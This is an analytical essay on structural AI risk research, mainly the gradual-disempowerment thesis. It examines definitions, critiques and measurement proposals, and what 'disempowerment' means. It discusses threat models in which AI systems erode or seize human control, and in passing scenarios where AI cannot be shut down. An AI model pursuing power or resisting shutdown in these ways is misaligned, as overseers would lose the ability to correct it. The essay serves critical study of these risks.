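# Is Structural AI Risk Research Vague, Unfalsifiable or Redundant?

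## What structural AI risk research claims, and what critics say about it

Structural AI risk research studies harms that arise because artificial intelligence changes the incentives, institutions and competition that shape what people do. These harms can occur without any machine malfunctioning or anyone intending them. The research grew out of AI governance, the study of how states, companies and international bodies should manage the technology, and political scientists, philosophers and AI safety researchers now contribute to it. Since 2025 its best-known thesis has been gradual disempowerment, the claim that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, and eventually irreversibly, even if no AI system ever seizes power. Some critics think the thesis is false, while others think the research is too imprecise to show whether it is true.

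### Accident, misuse and structure

The vocabulary of structural risk goes back to a short article by two political scientists, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They argued that analysts' habit of dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse left out a good deal. An accident, in their sense, is harm from an AI system that behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Misuse is harm from a person who uses AI unethically, as when a fraudster sends out fake videos to trick people into handing over their passwords. Structural risks come from the way a technology changes the situation in which everyone is acting. For example, if AI makes personal data cheaper to collect and more profitable to sell, companies will collect more of it, and people will have less privacy even though every system worked as designed and nobody set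 out to hurt them.

Their historical example is the railway. On one prominent reading of the origins of the First World War, interlocking train timetables forced European governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as the article acknowledges. If this reading is right, the railways contributed to the war even though they worked as intended.

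The practical test is to imagine a change in one person's behavior or circumstances, such as a more careful engineer or a fraudster who cannot get the tool. If that change would have prevented most of the harm, accident or misuse describes the case well enough. If the risk would have stayed about the same, because someone else under the same pressures would have done much the same thing, the cause is structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

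AI can change the structure. Nuclear deterrence, for instance, depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made missiles and submarines easier to track, a state might fear losing its weapons and escalate early in a crisis, and the war that followed might not involve AI at all. Structure can also shape what people do with AI. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone in a crash that commentators at first blamed on poor machine vision. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

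So one crash can be an accident and still have structural causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, concludes from this that structure is primarily a perspective on any risk and only secondarily a category of risks. On that reading, it makes sense to ask how much incentives contribute to a particular danger, but not what share of all AI risk is structural.

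The structural perspective also changes which remedies look promising. Better engineering reduces accidents and punishment deters some misuse, but neither does much about pressures that affect everyone at once. Those pressures require people to change their behaviour together, through domestic regulation and through international agreements, which no higher authority can impose. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as evidence that states can sometimes cooperate in this way. They also asked social scientists and historians to join the work, since many of them have spent their careers studying bad outcomes that nobody wanted.

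Their examples ranged from lost jobs to nuclear war, and they did not claim that structural pressures alone could end human civilisation. Later writers came closer to that claim. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, use the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse without recovery or a permanent dystopia. They argue that even AI no more capable than today's can be a risk factor, meaning that it can make a catastrophe from another source more likely, as a war between great powers would. For example, an AI arms race could sour relations between states and stop them from cooperating on other dangers.

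### The six claims of gradual disempowerment

In that argument, AI aggravates dangers that already exist. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues made the stronger claim that incremental progress in AI could cause an existential catastrophe by itself. A version of the paper later appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as a position paper titled *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

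Kulveit and colleagues' central term is alignment. AI safety researchers generally call an AI system aligned if it does what people want. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the term to whole societies, calling an economy or a state aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want, whether or not it is just. Their argument has six steps.

1. People live within large systems, such as economies, cultures and states, which they influence and which shape their future in turn. These systems are at present fairly well aligned, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
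2. Humans keep them aligned on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. They also keep them aligned without trying, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. This is implicit alignment, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.
3. If AI does the labour and the thinking, both the deliberate and the implicit influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
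4. These systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people. AI systems may chase those rewards more effectively than humans do, which would widen the gap.
5. The systems depend on one another, so drift in one makes drift in the others worse. A company can spend its economic power on changing the law, for instance, and then profit from the change.
6. If the systems drift far enough, especially together, humans will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, and may eventually be unable even to keep themselves alive. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an existential catastrophe.

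The argument rests mainly on implicit alignment, the idea that the economy serves people because they do most of the producing and most of the buying. A consumer in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because many farmers, shippers and baristas work for money, and she can pay for it mainly because she earns money from her own work. Nobody has to care about her for this to work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and labour has received around 60% of GDP for more than a century. If AI systems did the work, wages would no longer be the main way money reaches people, and firms would have less reason to cater for them. People would also have less deliberate influence, since a strike loses its force when the employer can replace the strikers with software.

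Kulveit and colleagues make the same case for states. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse an order. The paper's closest real-world comparison is the rentier state, which lives on oil revenue or similar income, so it needs its citizens less and can act with less regard for them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government could act with even less regard for its citizens if it drew its revenue from AI-run industries and its security from automated surveillance and autonomous weapons.

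The argument about culture borrows from evolutionary theory. Beliefs and customs have so far needed people to carry them, which limited how destructive they could become, because a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can create culture and pass it on among themselves, that limit no longer holds.

Competition motivates the handover. On this account, a firm that insists on close human oversight will lose to one that delegates to faster and cheaper AI systems, and a state that keeps humans in charge of its defence risks falling behind a rival that does not. Kulveit and colleagues also do not expect a healthy state to rescue a failing economy. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. The state would then be responsible for keeping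 the economy aligned just when people had the least leverage over it.

Society as a whole could move away from what people want even if every AI system faithfully followed its instructions. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and they add that nobody has a plausible, concrete plan for stopping this process. They describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people stay well off but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. In the harsher one, absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even their basic needs or freedoms.

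The paper relies mainly on argument and historical analogy. It also includes a simplified model, inspired by simulations from the economists Korinek and Suh, in which AI takes over a growing fraction of tasks until it does them all. Wages in the model rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete, so rising pay would not show that workers were safe.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative account

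The other main gradual scenario, a year older, comes from *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh 2024). Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts the usual "decisive" picture, in which a superintelligent machine causes one sudden catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative picture, many smaller AI-related disruptions wear down a society's resilience until some event triggers a collapse from which it does not recover. In her example, set in 2040, manipulation, security breaches, surveillance, economic instability and rights violations have already weakened institutions worldwide when a cyberattack on power grids across three continents sets off market crashes, unrest and war.

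Both scenarios build up slowly, but everyone would notice the final stage of Kasirzadeh's. In the milder form that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the economy could be growing quickly and public services running well while humans gradually lost influence.

### The objections

Some critics of structural AI risk research doubt that its thesis is true. Others object to its definitions or evidence, or doubt that it is worth people's time. People often confuse these two kinds of criticism, but a critic can make either without the other, since how well a forecast is argued doesn't determine whether it comes true.

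Critics object that gradual disempowerment is not a separate risk, because every convincing version of it depends either on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, or on power concentration, in which a small group gains control at the expense of everyone else. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, calls the thesis a "nice lens" on how competition contributes to those two dangers. Critics who take this view may still be very worried about AI.

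The philosopher Petr Jedlička doubts the thesis for a different reason. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he criticizes both gradual scenarios as technologically deterministic, meaning they treat technology as developing by its own logic and determining social change. He also objects that they leave out negative feedback, the protest and political reaction that would grow with the change and push against it.

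The remaining objections concern the research:

- Its problems are ill-defined: even *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which takes gradual disempowerment seriously, calls for a formal framework that would define it clearly.
- Its terms shift, so that "disempowerment" can mean humanity's permanent loss of control over its institutions or, in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use chatbots that itself separates the two senses, the distortion of one user's beliefs, values or actions.
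- It repeats older disciplines, since economists were studying what machines do to wages, and political scientists what oil revenue does to governments, well before AI safety researchers took an interest.
- Its claims are unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against them; Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, brought this charge against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and it is easy to extend to a slow process that could look like prosperity for years.
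- Its causal claims are unprovable, because wages, public trust and political institutions change for many reasons at once and nobody can isolate the part that AI played.
- It moves the goalposts: people who used to warn of a sudden machine takeover have switched to a slower catastrophe now that the fast one is harder to defend.
- It diverts researchers, money and political attention from more concrete dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, a complaint about priorities that could stand even if the thesis were true and the research careful.

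## Whether the field has well-defined problems

A problem is well defined if researchers know what would count as solving it. The objection is that structural AI risk research has few such problems because of how the idea began. Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced structural risk to cover what the categories of accident and misuse left out. Harms grouped together only because they fit no other category may need entirely different methods, and a result about one may not help with the next.

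### Where the category stops

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), by Sam Clarke and Whittlestone, treats structure mainly as a perspective. In a footnote, they say people could define structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important, but warn that this category would have vague boundaries. The Uber crash shows why, since nobody can measure what share of the cause was commercial pressure. Clarke later commented that bad outcomes often come from a mixture of malice, incompetence and incentives, and that it is unclear what it means for one of them to be "mostly" responsible. By then, sorting risks this way seemed unnecessary and confusing to Clarke.

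David Krueger, an AI researcher who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, defined the category much more broadly. In January 2023, in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, he argued that the "large majority" of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He reasoned that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of destroying it for a large personal benefit. Krueger counts even the classic story of a machine escaping its makers' control as structural, because the makers were racing and cutting corners. He recommends Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a primer, although it discourages claims about what share of risk is structural.

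Krueger and Justin both advocate the term "structural" but use it to make opposite points about responsibility. Krueger disliked the word "accident" because he thought it excused developers who should have known better. Justin, who wrote a forum post urging more work on structural risk, defines it as harm for which "no individual actor or action can be specifically blamed". One of Krueger's readers also thought "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong, and pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

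Other writers use "systemic" to mean much the same thing as "structural". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, which arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has a similar third category. But *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) includes rogue AI in its list of systemic risks, drawing on the European Union's AI Act, where the term covers harms to public health, security, rights or society as a whole. Sources therefore differ on whether rogue AI is a systemic risk.

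Other categories of AI risk also have unclear boundaries. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that many of more than 1,600 documented AI risks do not fit cleanly into any single category. *The AI risk repository* (2024) codes risks by whether humans or AI systems cause them, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it comes before or after deployment. There was enough information to code 86% of its 1,725 risks. A harm that comes from competition among many firms would probably go in the repository's "other" level, together with risks whose cause is ambiguous or unspecified. A field can still make progress without exact boundaries, as chemistry does without a precise border with physics. Unclear boundaries start to matter when people have to decide who will work on what.

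### What Google DeepMind left out

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It identifies four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, structural risks, and mistakes, in which an AI system causes harm without knowing it. The strategy covers only misuse and misalignment. Allan Dafoe, who helped introduce the idea of structural risk in 2019, is a co-author.

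They set mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should make severe harm from them much less likely. Their reasons for setting structural risks aside are different:

- Structural risks are "a much bigger category", and each one often needs a bespoke approach.
- An AI developer finds them much harder to address, because they often require new norms or institutions.
- What should count as a solution may require a broader political discussion, and a single technical solution for all or most of them is unlikely.

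They call structural risks serious and describe governance as at least as important as technical work. They also expect some of their own work to help, since better methods for training models towards a chosen target would let regulators hold models to rules that are hard to state exactly.

Shah and colleagues chose their risk areas to group harms that similar mitigations could address. If each structural risk needs its own approach, structural risk is the one area that fails this test, and it is a leftover category within their scheme. Their examples support this. They include AI companions that distract people from human relationships, the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, dictatorships that surveillance makes more stable, and deniable attacks that upset military balances. They also include the possibility that AI systems are conscious and that people owe them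 ethical treatment, which is hard to connect with incentives or competition.

The paper also defines structural risk twice. It first defines structural risks as harms that arise from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and that would have happened even if one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls had been different. This is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, with AI systems added. The paper later defines them as harms that nobody intends and whose causes last long enough that there is, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. The two definitions can classify the same harm differently. Suppose AI has made missiles easier to find, and two nuclear powers have minutes to decide whether to fire. Changing one officer's behaviour might not prevent the war, so the war could meet the first definition. It might not meet the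 second, because there was plenty of time only if we count the years of military development before the crisis.

This is decent evidence that the category is hard to use for planning, but weaker evidence that the problems inside it are ill-defined. A company that builds models will naturally prefer problems it can solve by changing models, and a finance ministry might sort the same risks differently. The areas Shah and colleagues chose also have unclear boundaries. They leave the threshold for severe harm unspecified, and their definition of misalignment depends on what an AI system "knows", a word they admit to using very broadly.

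### A test that can start tomorrow

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new model could give a hacker serious help in attacking critical infrastructure. Under the method Shah and colleagues describe, the team works out plausible routes to harm and the level of capability each would require. It then builds a set of tasks that stand in for that capability and sets the score that corresponds to the threshold. If the model falls well short despite a real effort to get its best performance, the team has evidence that the model cannot yet give that help. If the model reaches the score, the team needs to put safeguards in place. Teams that disagree about the result can run the tests again.

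Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, asks whether there are ways to keep society operating at "human speed" for an appreciable time once AGI exists. Anyone who takes this up must first decide what the speed of a society is, given that computers already trade shares in fractions of a second while court cases take years. They must also decide how long is appreciable, and whether an answer would be a law, a technology or a proof that nothing will work. Two people could each spend a year on the question and reach different answers without disagreeing, because they had interpreted it differently.

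The contrast makes the capability test look slightly better than it is. The test is precise partly because it measures performance on proxy tasks and leaves the link between scores and real-world harm for later. Shah and colleagues concede that researchers still need to work out how the difficulty of extracting a dangerous capability relates to the overall risk. That link can be as uncertain as anything in the structural literature.

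Precise questions can also be the wrong ones. Justin gives the example of the economist William Stanley Jevons, who worried in the nineteenth century that Britain would run out of coal. His question was clear, but he did not explore what would happen if people kept burning fossil fuels, so he missed climate change. Justin suspects that today's focus on misuse and misalignment makes the same mistake. The example has limits, though, because climate change became a subject scientists could work on when people asked precise questions about it, as the chemist Svante Arrhenius did in 1896 when he calculated how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide rose.

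### Kilian's scheme and Douglas's list

Two researchers have tried to give the field more definite work. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, tried to replace the leftover category with a classification that has parts of its own. He works at the Transformative Futures Institute, and he defines structural risks as the dynamics that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within society, including chains of events, incentives and imbalances of power. Clarke and Whittlestone had separated AI risks with structural causes from other risks that AI partly causes. Kilian keeps a similar split and adds feedback loops:

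- **Antecedent structural causes:** a social force comes first and makes an AI danger worse. For example, the software world's habit of publishing its work can lead a developer to release a powerful model whose safety guardrails other people can strip out.
- **Antecedent AI system causes:** the AI comes first and changes society, as when recommendation algorithms shift what people believe.
- **Deleterious feedback loops:** each drives the other. Companies race to deploy, governments invest for reasons of national security, and the companies race harder.

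This is tidier than "everything else", but its boundaries are unclear. Kilian writes that all structural risks involve feedback loops, so the feedback loop class overlaps with the other two. One of his examples of an AI system cause is a person using AI to design a biological weapon, which most writers would call misuse. He calls the sorting "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem" and agrees with Clarke that structure may be clearer as a perspective. He also cites Clarke, alongside Krueger, for the view that most AI risks are inherently structural, although Clarke and Whittlestone had declined to count risks that way.

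Kilian's plans for measurement look more promising. He traces three drivers (trust, power and incentives) from individuals up to the whole world, and proposes using this map to inform a Structural Risk Index and simulations with many interacting agents. Anyone who builds such an index has to decide how to measure something like trust between states, and others can then dispute that choice.

Douglas posted his list, *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, on the forum LessWrong in May 2025, four months after the paper he wrote with Kulveit and colleagues. He estimated that a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the projects in 10 to 20 hours. He also promised to comment on the first ten one-page plans he was sent, and had received seven by the post's last update.

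Some of the projects are concrete. Historians could study how the British aristocracy lost its power with little bloodshed, or how Norway avoided becoming a rentier state. Programmers could simulate hundreds of AI agents and watch which ideas spread among them. Engineers could build benchmarks for how well people work together with an AI system, which would give companies a reason to build AI that complements workers. Other projects are much vaguer. Douglas thinks the most helpful project would be to describe coherent, feasible and positive futures, which was then roughly his main focus. He also wants someone to explain the parts of the thesis that go beyond competition, since many readers had taken the paper to be about competition alone. He admits that these parts are harder to articulate and that the paper did not explain them perfectly.

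The concrete projects are therefore not closely tied to the central questions. Under the list, a reader asked why better teamwork between people and AI would help if full automation arrives soon afterwards. Douglas replied that the period in which a person with an AI system outperforms the AI system alone is especially useful, and so worth extending. The reader was not persuaded, and added that they could not form a coherent model of gradual disempowerment that matched the paper's claims. Someone without such a model can judge whether a benchmark is well made, but not whether it makes gradual disempowerment less likely.

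### Vagueness as a stage

A defender can reply that all this is normal for a young field. AI alignment researchers often call their own work "preparadigmatic", a term that comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that a mature science rests on a paradigm, an achievement so convincing that researchers agree to build on it. Before a field has its first paradigm, rival schools each start again from the foundations and collect whatever facts are readily available. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many theories of electricity as important experimenters, until Benjamin Franklin's work gave them a common starting point. A paradigm also supplies puzzles, which are problems that researchers can expect to have solutions. On Kuhn's account, then, it is a mistake to demand well-defined problems from a field that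 does not yet have a paradigm.

Douglas makes a version of this argument about the hardest item on his list, a formal theory of how a civilisation and its members influence each other. He suspects that most of the pieces already exist and that the answer will seem obvious in hindsight, as he thinks information theory and game theory did. He also guesses researchers may have to wait for more capable, aligned AI systems to solve the full problem.

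The defence is inconclusive because a field with no future looks much the same at this stage. Kuhn later wrote that astrologers had rules to apply but no puzzles to solve, and he left open which parts of social science had acquired a paradigm. Kulveit and colleagues borrow their argument about culture from the study of how ideas spread, and some of that work succeeded and some failed. In 1976 Richard Dawkins proposed that tunes, beliefs and habits, which he called memes, copy themselves from mind to mind rather as genes do. Memetics had its own journal by 1997, but its practitioners never agreed on what counted as one meme. In 2002 Bruce Edmonds, a researcher in social simulation, challenged them to produce, among other things, one conclusive case study. In 2005, in the journal's last volume, he concluded that memetics had failed to produce substantive results.

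Research on cultural evolution began with a similar idea and became more precise. Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman in 1981, and Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson in 1985, wrote equations for how a trait passes to people from parents, teachers and peers. Researchers could then measure how closely students resembled their parents in religion or politics, and run experiments on whether people copy the majority more often than they would if they copied people at random. Their remaining disagreements are about quantities they can all measure.

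If structural risk research is developing as the field of cultural evolution did, then since 2019 it should have agreed on shared definitions, produced results that others build on, and settled some of its questions.

Definitions have changed a little but share a common core, since Shah and colleagues' first definition is essentially the 2019 test. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), which applies the structural perspective to people who use AI tools for help with uncertain problems, defines structural risks more loosely, as risks that stem from interactions between components of the surrounding system. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* called for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, and in June 2026 there was still none, even for military AI alone. In August Jedlička called the gradual scenarios "insufficiently sociologically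 specified".

The best formal definition so far covers only one person. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers someone who takes advice from an AI system, and measures their disempowerment at time $t$ as

$$Dis_t = V_{u_0}^{\text{alone}}(x_0) - \mathbb{E}[V_t^{\text{beh}}]$$

The first term is what the person could have attained without an adviser, and the second is the value they can expect given how they and the adviser actually behave. Both use the person's initial goals, $u_0$, and the paper leaves for later the case in which the advice changes them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) does address whole societies, and it represents effective human agency as a number from 0 to 1. But it presents the number as conceptual shorthand, leaves open how influence is divided among people, and acknowledges that deciding which kinds of influence matter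 requires a normative judgment.

Since 2025, the field has done better at producing work that others build on. *Who's in Charge?* adds a step to Kulveit and colleagues' account. It argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI systems before they compete with autonomous AI, and that if those teams win while expressing values that human-only teams would not, important work will drift away from human values. *The Veto Variable* (2026) compares Kulveit and colleagues' argument from competition with its formal derivation, in which human override is a disadvantage to an AI system whatever its goal. Memetics lacked this kind of exchange for long stretches. However, both papers draw on an argument by Kulveit and colleagues that nobody has yet confirmed as a finding.

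Answered questions are much harder to find. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues named three priorities: distinguishing helpful AI assistance from the displacement of human influence, finding the thresholds beyond which influence becomes critically compromised, and measuring how well interventions work. In June 2026, the paper on military AI listed all three as work still to be done. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on the path from AGI to superintelligence published the same month, described the effects of widely available AGI on economics, politics and other parts of society as "currently poorly understood". The historical cases on Douglas's list may be the easiest place to start answering questions, since the evidence about the British aristocracy is already in the archives.

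## What "human disempowerment" means, and how its meaning shifts

Writers on AI differ on what it would mean for humanity to lose power, and sometimes the meaning shifts within a single argument. Historians of the British aristocracy face the same question. Some noble families stayed rich and kept their seats in the House of Lords long after they had stopped running the country, so whether and when they lost power depends on whether power means office, wealth or the ability to get one's way.

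### Stretching and equivocation

In the decades after the Second World War, the number of states rose from about 80 towards 150, and political scientists began comparing all of them using concepts that earlier writers had developed from Western politics. Sartori (1970), in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, argued that his colleagues had taken the easy way out by widening those concepts until they fitted everywhere, which he called conceptual stretching. A stretched term covers more cases only by being less informative about each one. If "political participation" includes both choosing to vote and attending a rally on a dictator's orders, a researcher can correctly report high participation in democracies and dictatorships alike, but the finding will be nearly worthless.

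Sartori did not think measurement could fix this, because researchers have to know what they are measuring before they can say how much of it there is. He didn't insist on numbers, and he sympathised with the person who has no thermometer and still manages to say a great deal with "hot" and "cold".

Equivocation, a related mistake, occurs when a key word changes meaning between one premise and another, or between a premise and the conclusion. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) gives the example of an argument that whenever someone gains power, someone else loses it; that AI systems will gain power; and that humans will therefore probably lose it. The word "power" changes meaning between the two premises. The first premise holds for illegitimate power *over* people, because a tyrant needs someone to tyrannise. But AI systems are usually expected to gain power because money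 and technology help with almost any goal, and these give them power *to* do things. One person can gain that kind of power without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may get rich while other people gain years of life.

Bales concludes that this argument is invalid, but not that humans are safe. AI systems could still disempower people by competing with them for scarce resources, for instance. The step to disempowerment needs its own argument, because it doesn't follow from the meaning of "power".

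### Six senses of the word

Writers on AI use "disempowerment" for at least six things:

- **Loss of wages:** employers no longer pay for human work.
- **Loss of income share:** people may get richer, but a shrinking part of total income goes to them.
- **Loss of decisions:** AI systems decide what firms and governments do.
- **Loss of political voice:** votes, strikes and protests stop affecting the state.
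- **Loss of control over the future:** humanity can no longer steer civilisation.
- **Inability to survive:** people cannot obtain food, land or energy.

There are narrower uses too, such as the "situational disempowerment" of individual chatbot users in *Who's in Charge?*.

Kulveit and colleagues divide this range into relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people might live well on dividends or government payments while almost all economic activity serves AI operations that mean nothing to them. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and even what the law was. Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural effects to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped them make more elaborate art and share it more widely, yet their cultures are marginal within the states they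 live in.

In absolute disempowerment, AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, or firms might turn to more profitable business and stop maintaining the supply chains that keep humans alive. A state could come to treat human decision-making as a security risk and eliminate it.

This distinction improves on a single word, but "absolute" sometimes means that people are destitute and sometimes that they have lost all influence. For the economy, absolute disempowerment mostly means that people struggle to meet basic needs. But Kulveit and colleagues also include the loss of any meaningful say in economic decisions, and they compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed and housed. Comfortable people with no influence could therefore count as absolutely disempowered or not, depending on which meaning applies. For culture, absolute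 disempowerment can simply mean that people no longer understand or benefit from what AI systems produce.

Bales sorts cases by the kind of power that people lose:

- **Domination:** AI systems have illegitimate power over humans. The legitimacy condition matters because a basketball coach has power over a team without disempowering it, if the players consent and the coach works for their benefit.
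- **Incapacitation:** people lose the capacity to build a good life for themselves, including getting food and shelter and forming friendships.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

These do not always occur together. An AI system might gain power over people by employing them at good wages, and their daily lives might improve. If one human dictator ruled the world, billions of people would lose their political voice, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense because a human would still be in control.

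Bales is mainly concerned with AI systems that seize power. He notes that many systems with modest goals could together disenfranchise humanity without any of them aiming to, but he sets that scenario aside because he thinks it needs its own paper. The scenario is close to the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Barnett's complaint

Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objected to the word "disempowerment" before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared. He was commenting on the philosopher Leonard Dung's paper *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* (Dung 2024), which argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Barnett complained that the word did not distinguish between two futures. In one, humans receive less than 1% of world income, but they have a high standard of living and AI systems generally treat them well. In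 the other, humans live in perpetual poverty and oppression. He considered the first acceptable and more or less the default, and the second much worse and less likely.

He called the result a motte-and-bailey, in which someone defends a modest claim and then acts as if they had established a bolder one. Dung could show that some outcome in a broad range was likely and then imply that it was bad, even though the range included good outcomes.

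Dung agreed that he could have defined the term more clearly and said he had mainly meant oppression or extinction. He thought the ambiguity affected only the premise that disempowering humanity would be useful to AI systems with a wide range of misaligned goals. If such systems would rather compromise with humans than destroy them, Barnett's comfortable future becomes much more likely than the oppressive one. Dung's concession is a large one, because this premise connects misaligned AI to humanity losing everything.

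Barnett later ran into the same problem and had to explain that an earlier comment of his had not separated violent disempowerment, in which AI systems take power by force, from peaceful disempowerment, in which humans hand it over through law and trade. In January 2025 he asked Kulveit and colleagues on a forum whether gradual, peaceful disempowerment might be good from an impartial point of view. His main example was the aristocracy, whose decline after the industrial revolution few people regret.

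The example supports his claim that a group's loss of relative power can be harmless. It is weaker evidence about humanity, because the aristocrats lost their power to other people and went on living alongside them as citizens. Kulveit and colleagues mention the same aristocrats, but cite a writer who argues that owning capital did not protect them.

### A worked example

Imagine a country of 100 people that produces $10 million of goods and services a year. Wages make up 60% of this, or $6 million, and the rest goes to the owners of capital, all of whom are human. Average income is $100,000.

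AI then does all the work. Output grows tenfold to $100 million, and labour's share falls to zero. Humans own 90% of the capital, while AI systems control the other 10% on their own account and make most business decisions. Humans receive $90 million a year, so their average income has risen ninefold to $900,000.

| Sense of "disempowerment" | Does the example meet it? |
|---|---|
| Loss of wages | Yes, completely |
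| Loss of income share | Labour's share has gone, but the human share has fallen only from 100% to 90% |
| Loss of decisions | Yes, for most business decisions |
| Loss of political voice | Unknown, since the example doesn't describe the government |
| Loss of control over the future | Unknown, since it depends on whether people can redirect or replace the AI managers |
| Inability to survive | Not on average, but possible for anyone without capital or public support |

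Average income can hide large inequality. If everyone used to earn the same wage and half the people own no capital, that half has gone from $60,000 a year to nothing, while the other half receives an average of $1.8 million. Both of Barnett's futures then occur in the same economy, though the poverty results from how humans distribute income among themselves. Even the owners may be less well off than these figures suggest, because AI firms could bid up the price of land and energy.

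Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's. In this example that share is 10% if it means the income AI systems keep, and close to 100% if it means the output they produce.

### The word in the six claims

Kulveit and colleagues use several of these senses in their six claims. In the third, they move from people losing their role as workers and thinkers to people losing influence. The fourth is about bad results, and the fifth adds political voice. The word "disempowered" appears only in the sixth, where it means being "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

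That is much stronger than having less influence. In the worked example, the economy no longer relies on human labour at all, which fully meets the third claim's condition. But people still receive 90% of income and may well be able to command resources, so a collapse in wages does not by itself mean that humans lose control. To get from the third claim to the sixth, the argument needs the further premise that ownership, law and political organisation will also fail, which is disputed. Kulveit and colleagues offer reasons for it, chiefly competition between firms and the way trouble in one system spreads to others, so the argument is not simply an equivocation.

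The sixth claim is also ambiguous about what makes the outcome an existential catastrophe, because "such an outcome" could refer to either the loss of influence or the inability to survive. Almost everyone will agree that being unable to survive is a catastrophe, but on that reading the argument has to show that things would go that far. If the phrase refers to the loss of influence, the argument has less to prove about the future but more to prove about values.

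Kulveit and colleagues seem to accept the broader reading, at least for the economy. They say that if people lived comfortably but could not direct resources towards their own ends, humanity would have lost an enormous amount of potential. They are more cautious about culture, where they say relative disempowerment is "not obviously bad in and of itself". Barnett's disagreement with them is therefore largely moral, and better forecasts of wages or growth would not settle it.

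The argument also requires the loss to be permanent, which none of the first five claims establishes. GideonF (2025) calls this a critical gap in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, a post written during a research project that Kulveit, Douglas and two of their co-authors mentored. The post sketches eight ways the loss could become permanent even if engineers knew how to build AI systems that shut down when asked. For example, a law might give AI systems a right not to be shut down, or society might come to depend on them so heavily that nobody dares to switch them off.

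### Is delegation a loss?

People often hand decisions to others, as when patients defer to surgeons or savers let fund managers choose their shares. If a well-aligned AI system made better decisions than its owner, and in the owner's interest, it seems odd to say that the owner had lost power. Kulveit and colleagues can't treat every such handover as disempowerment, because one of their proposed remedies is to develop AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and remain competitive.

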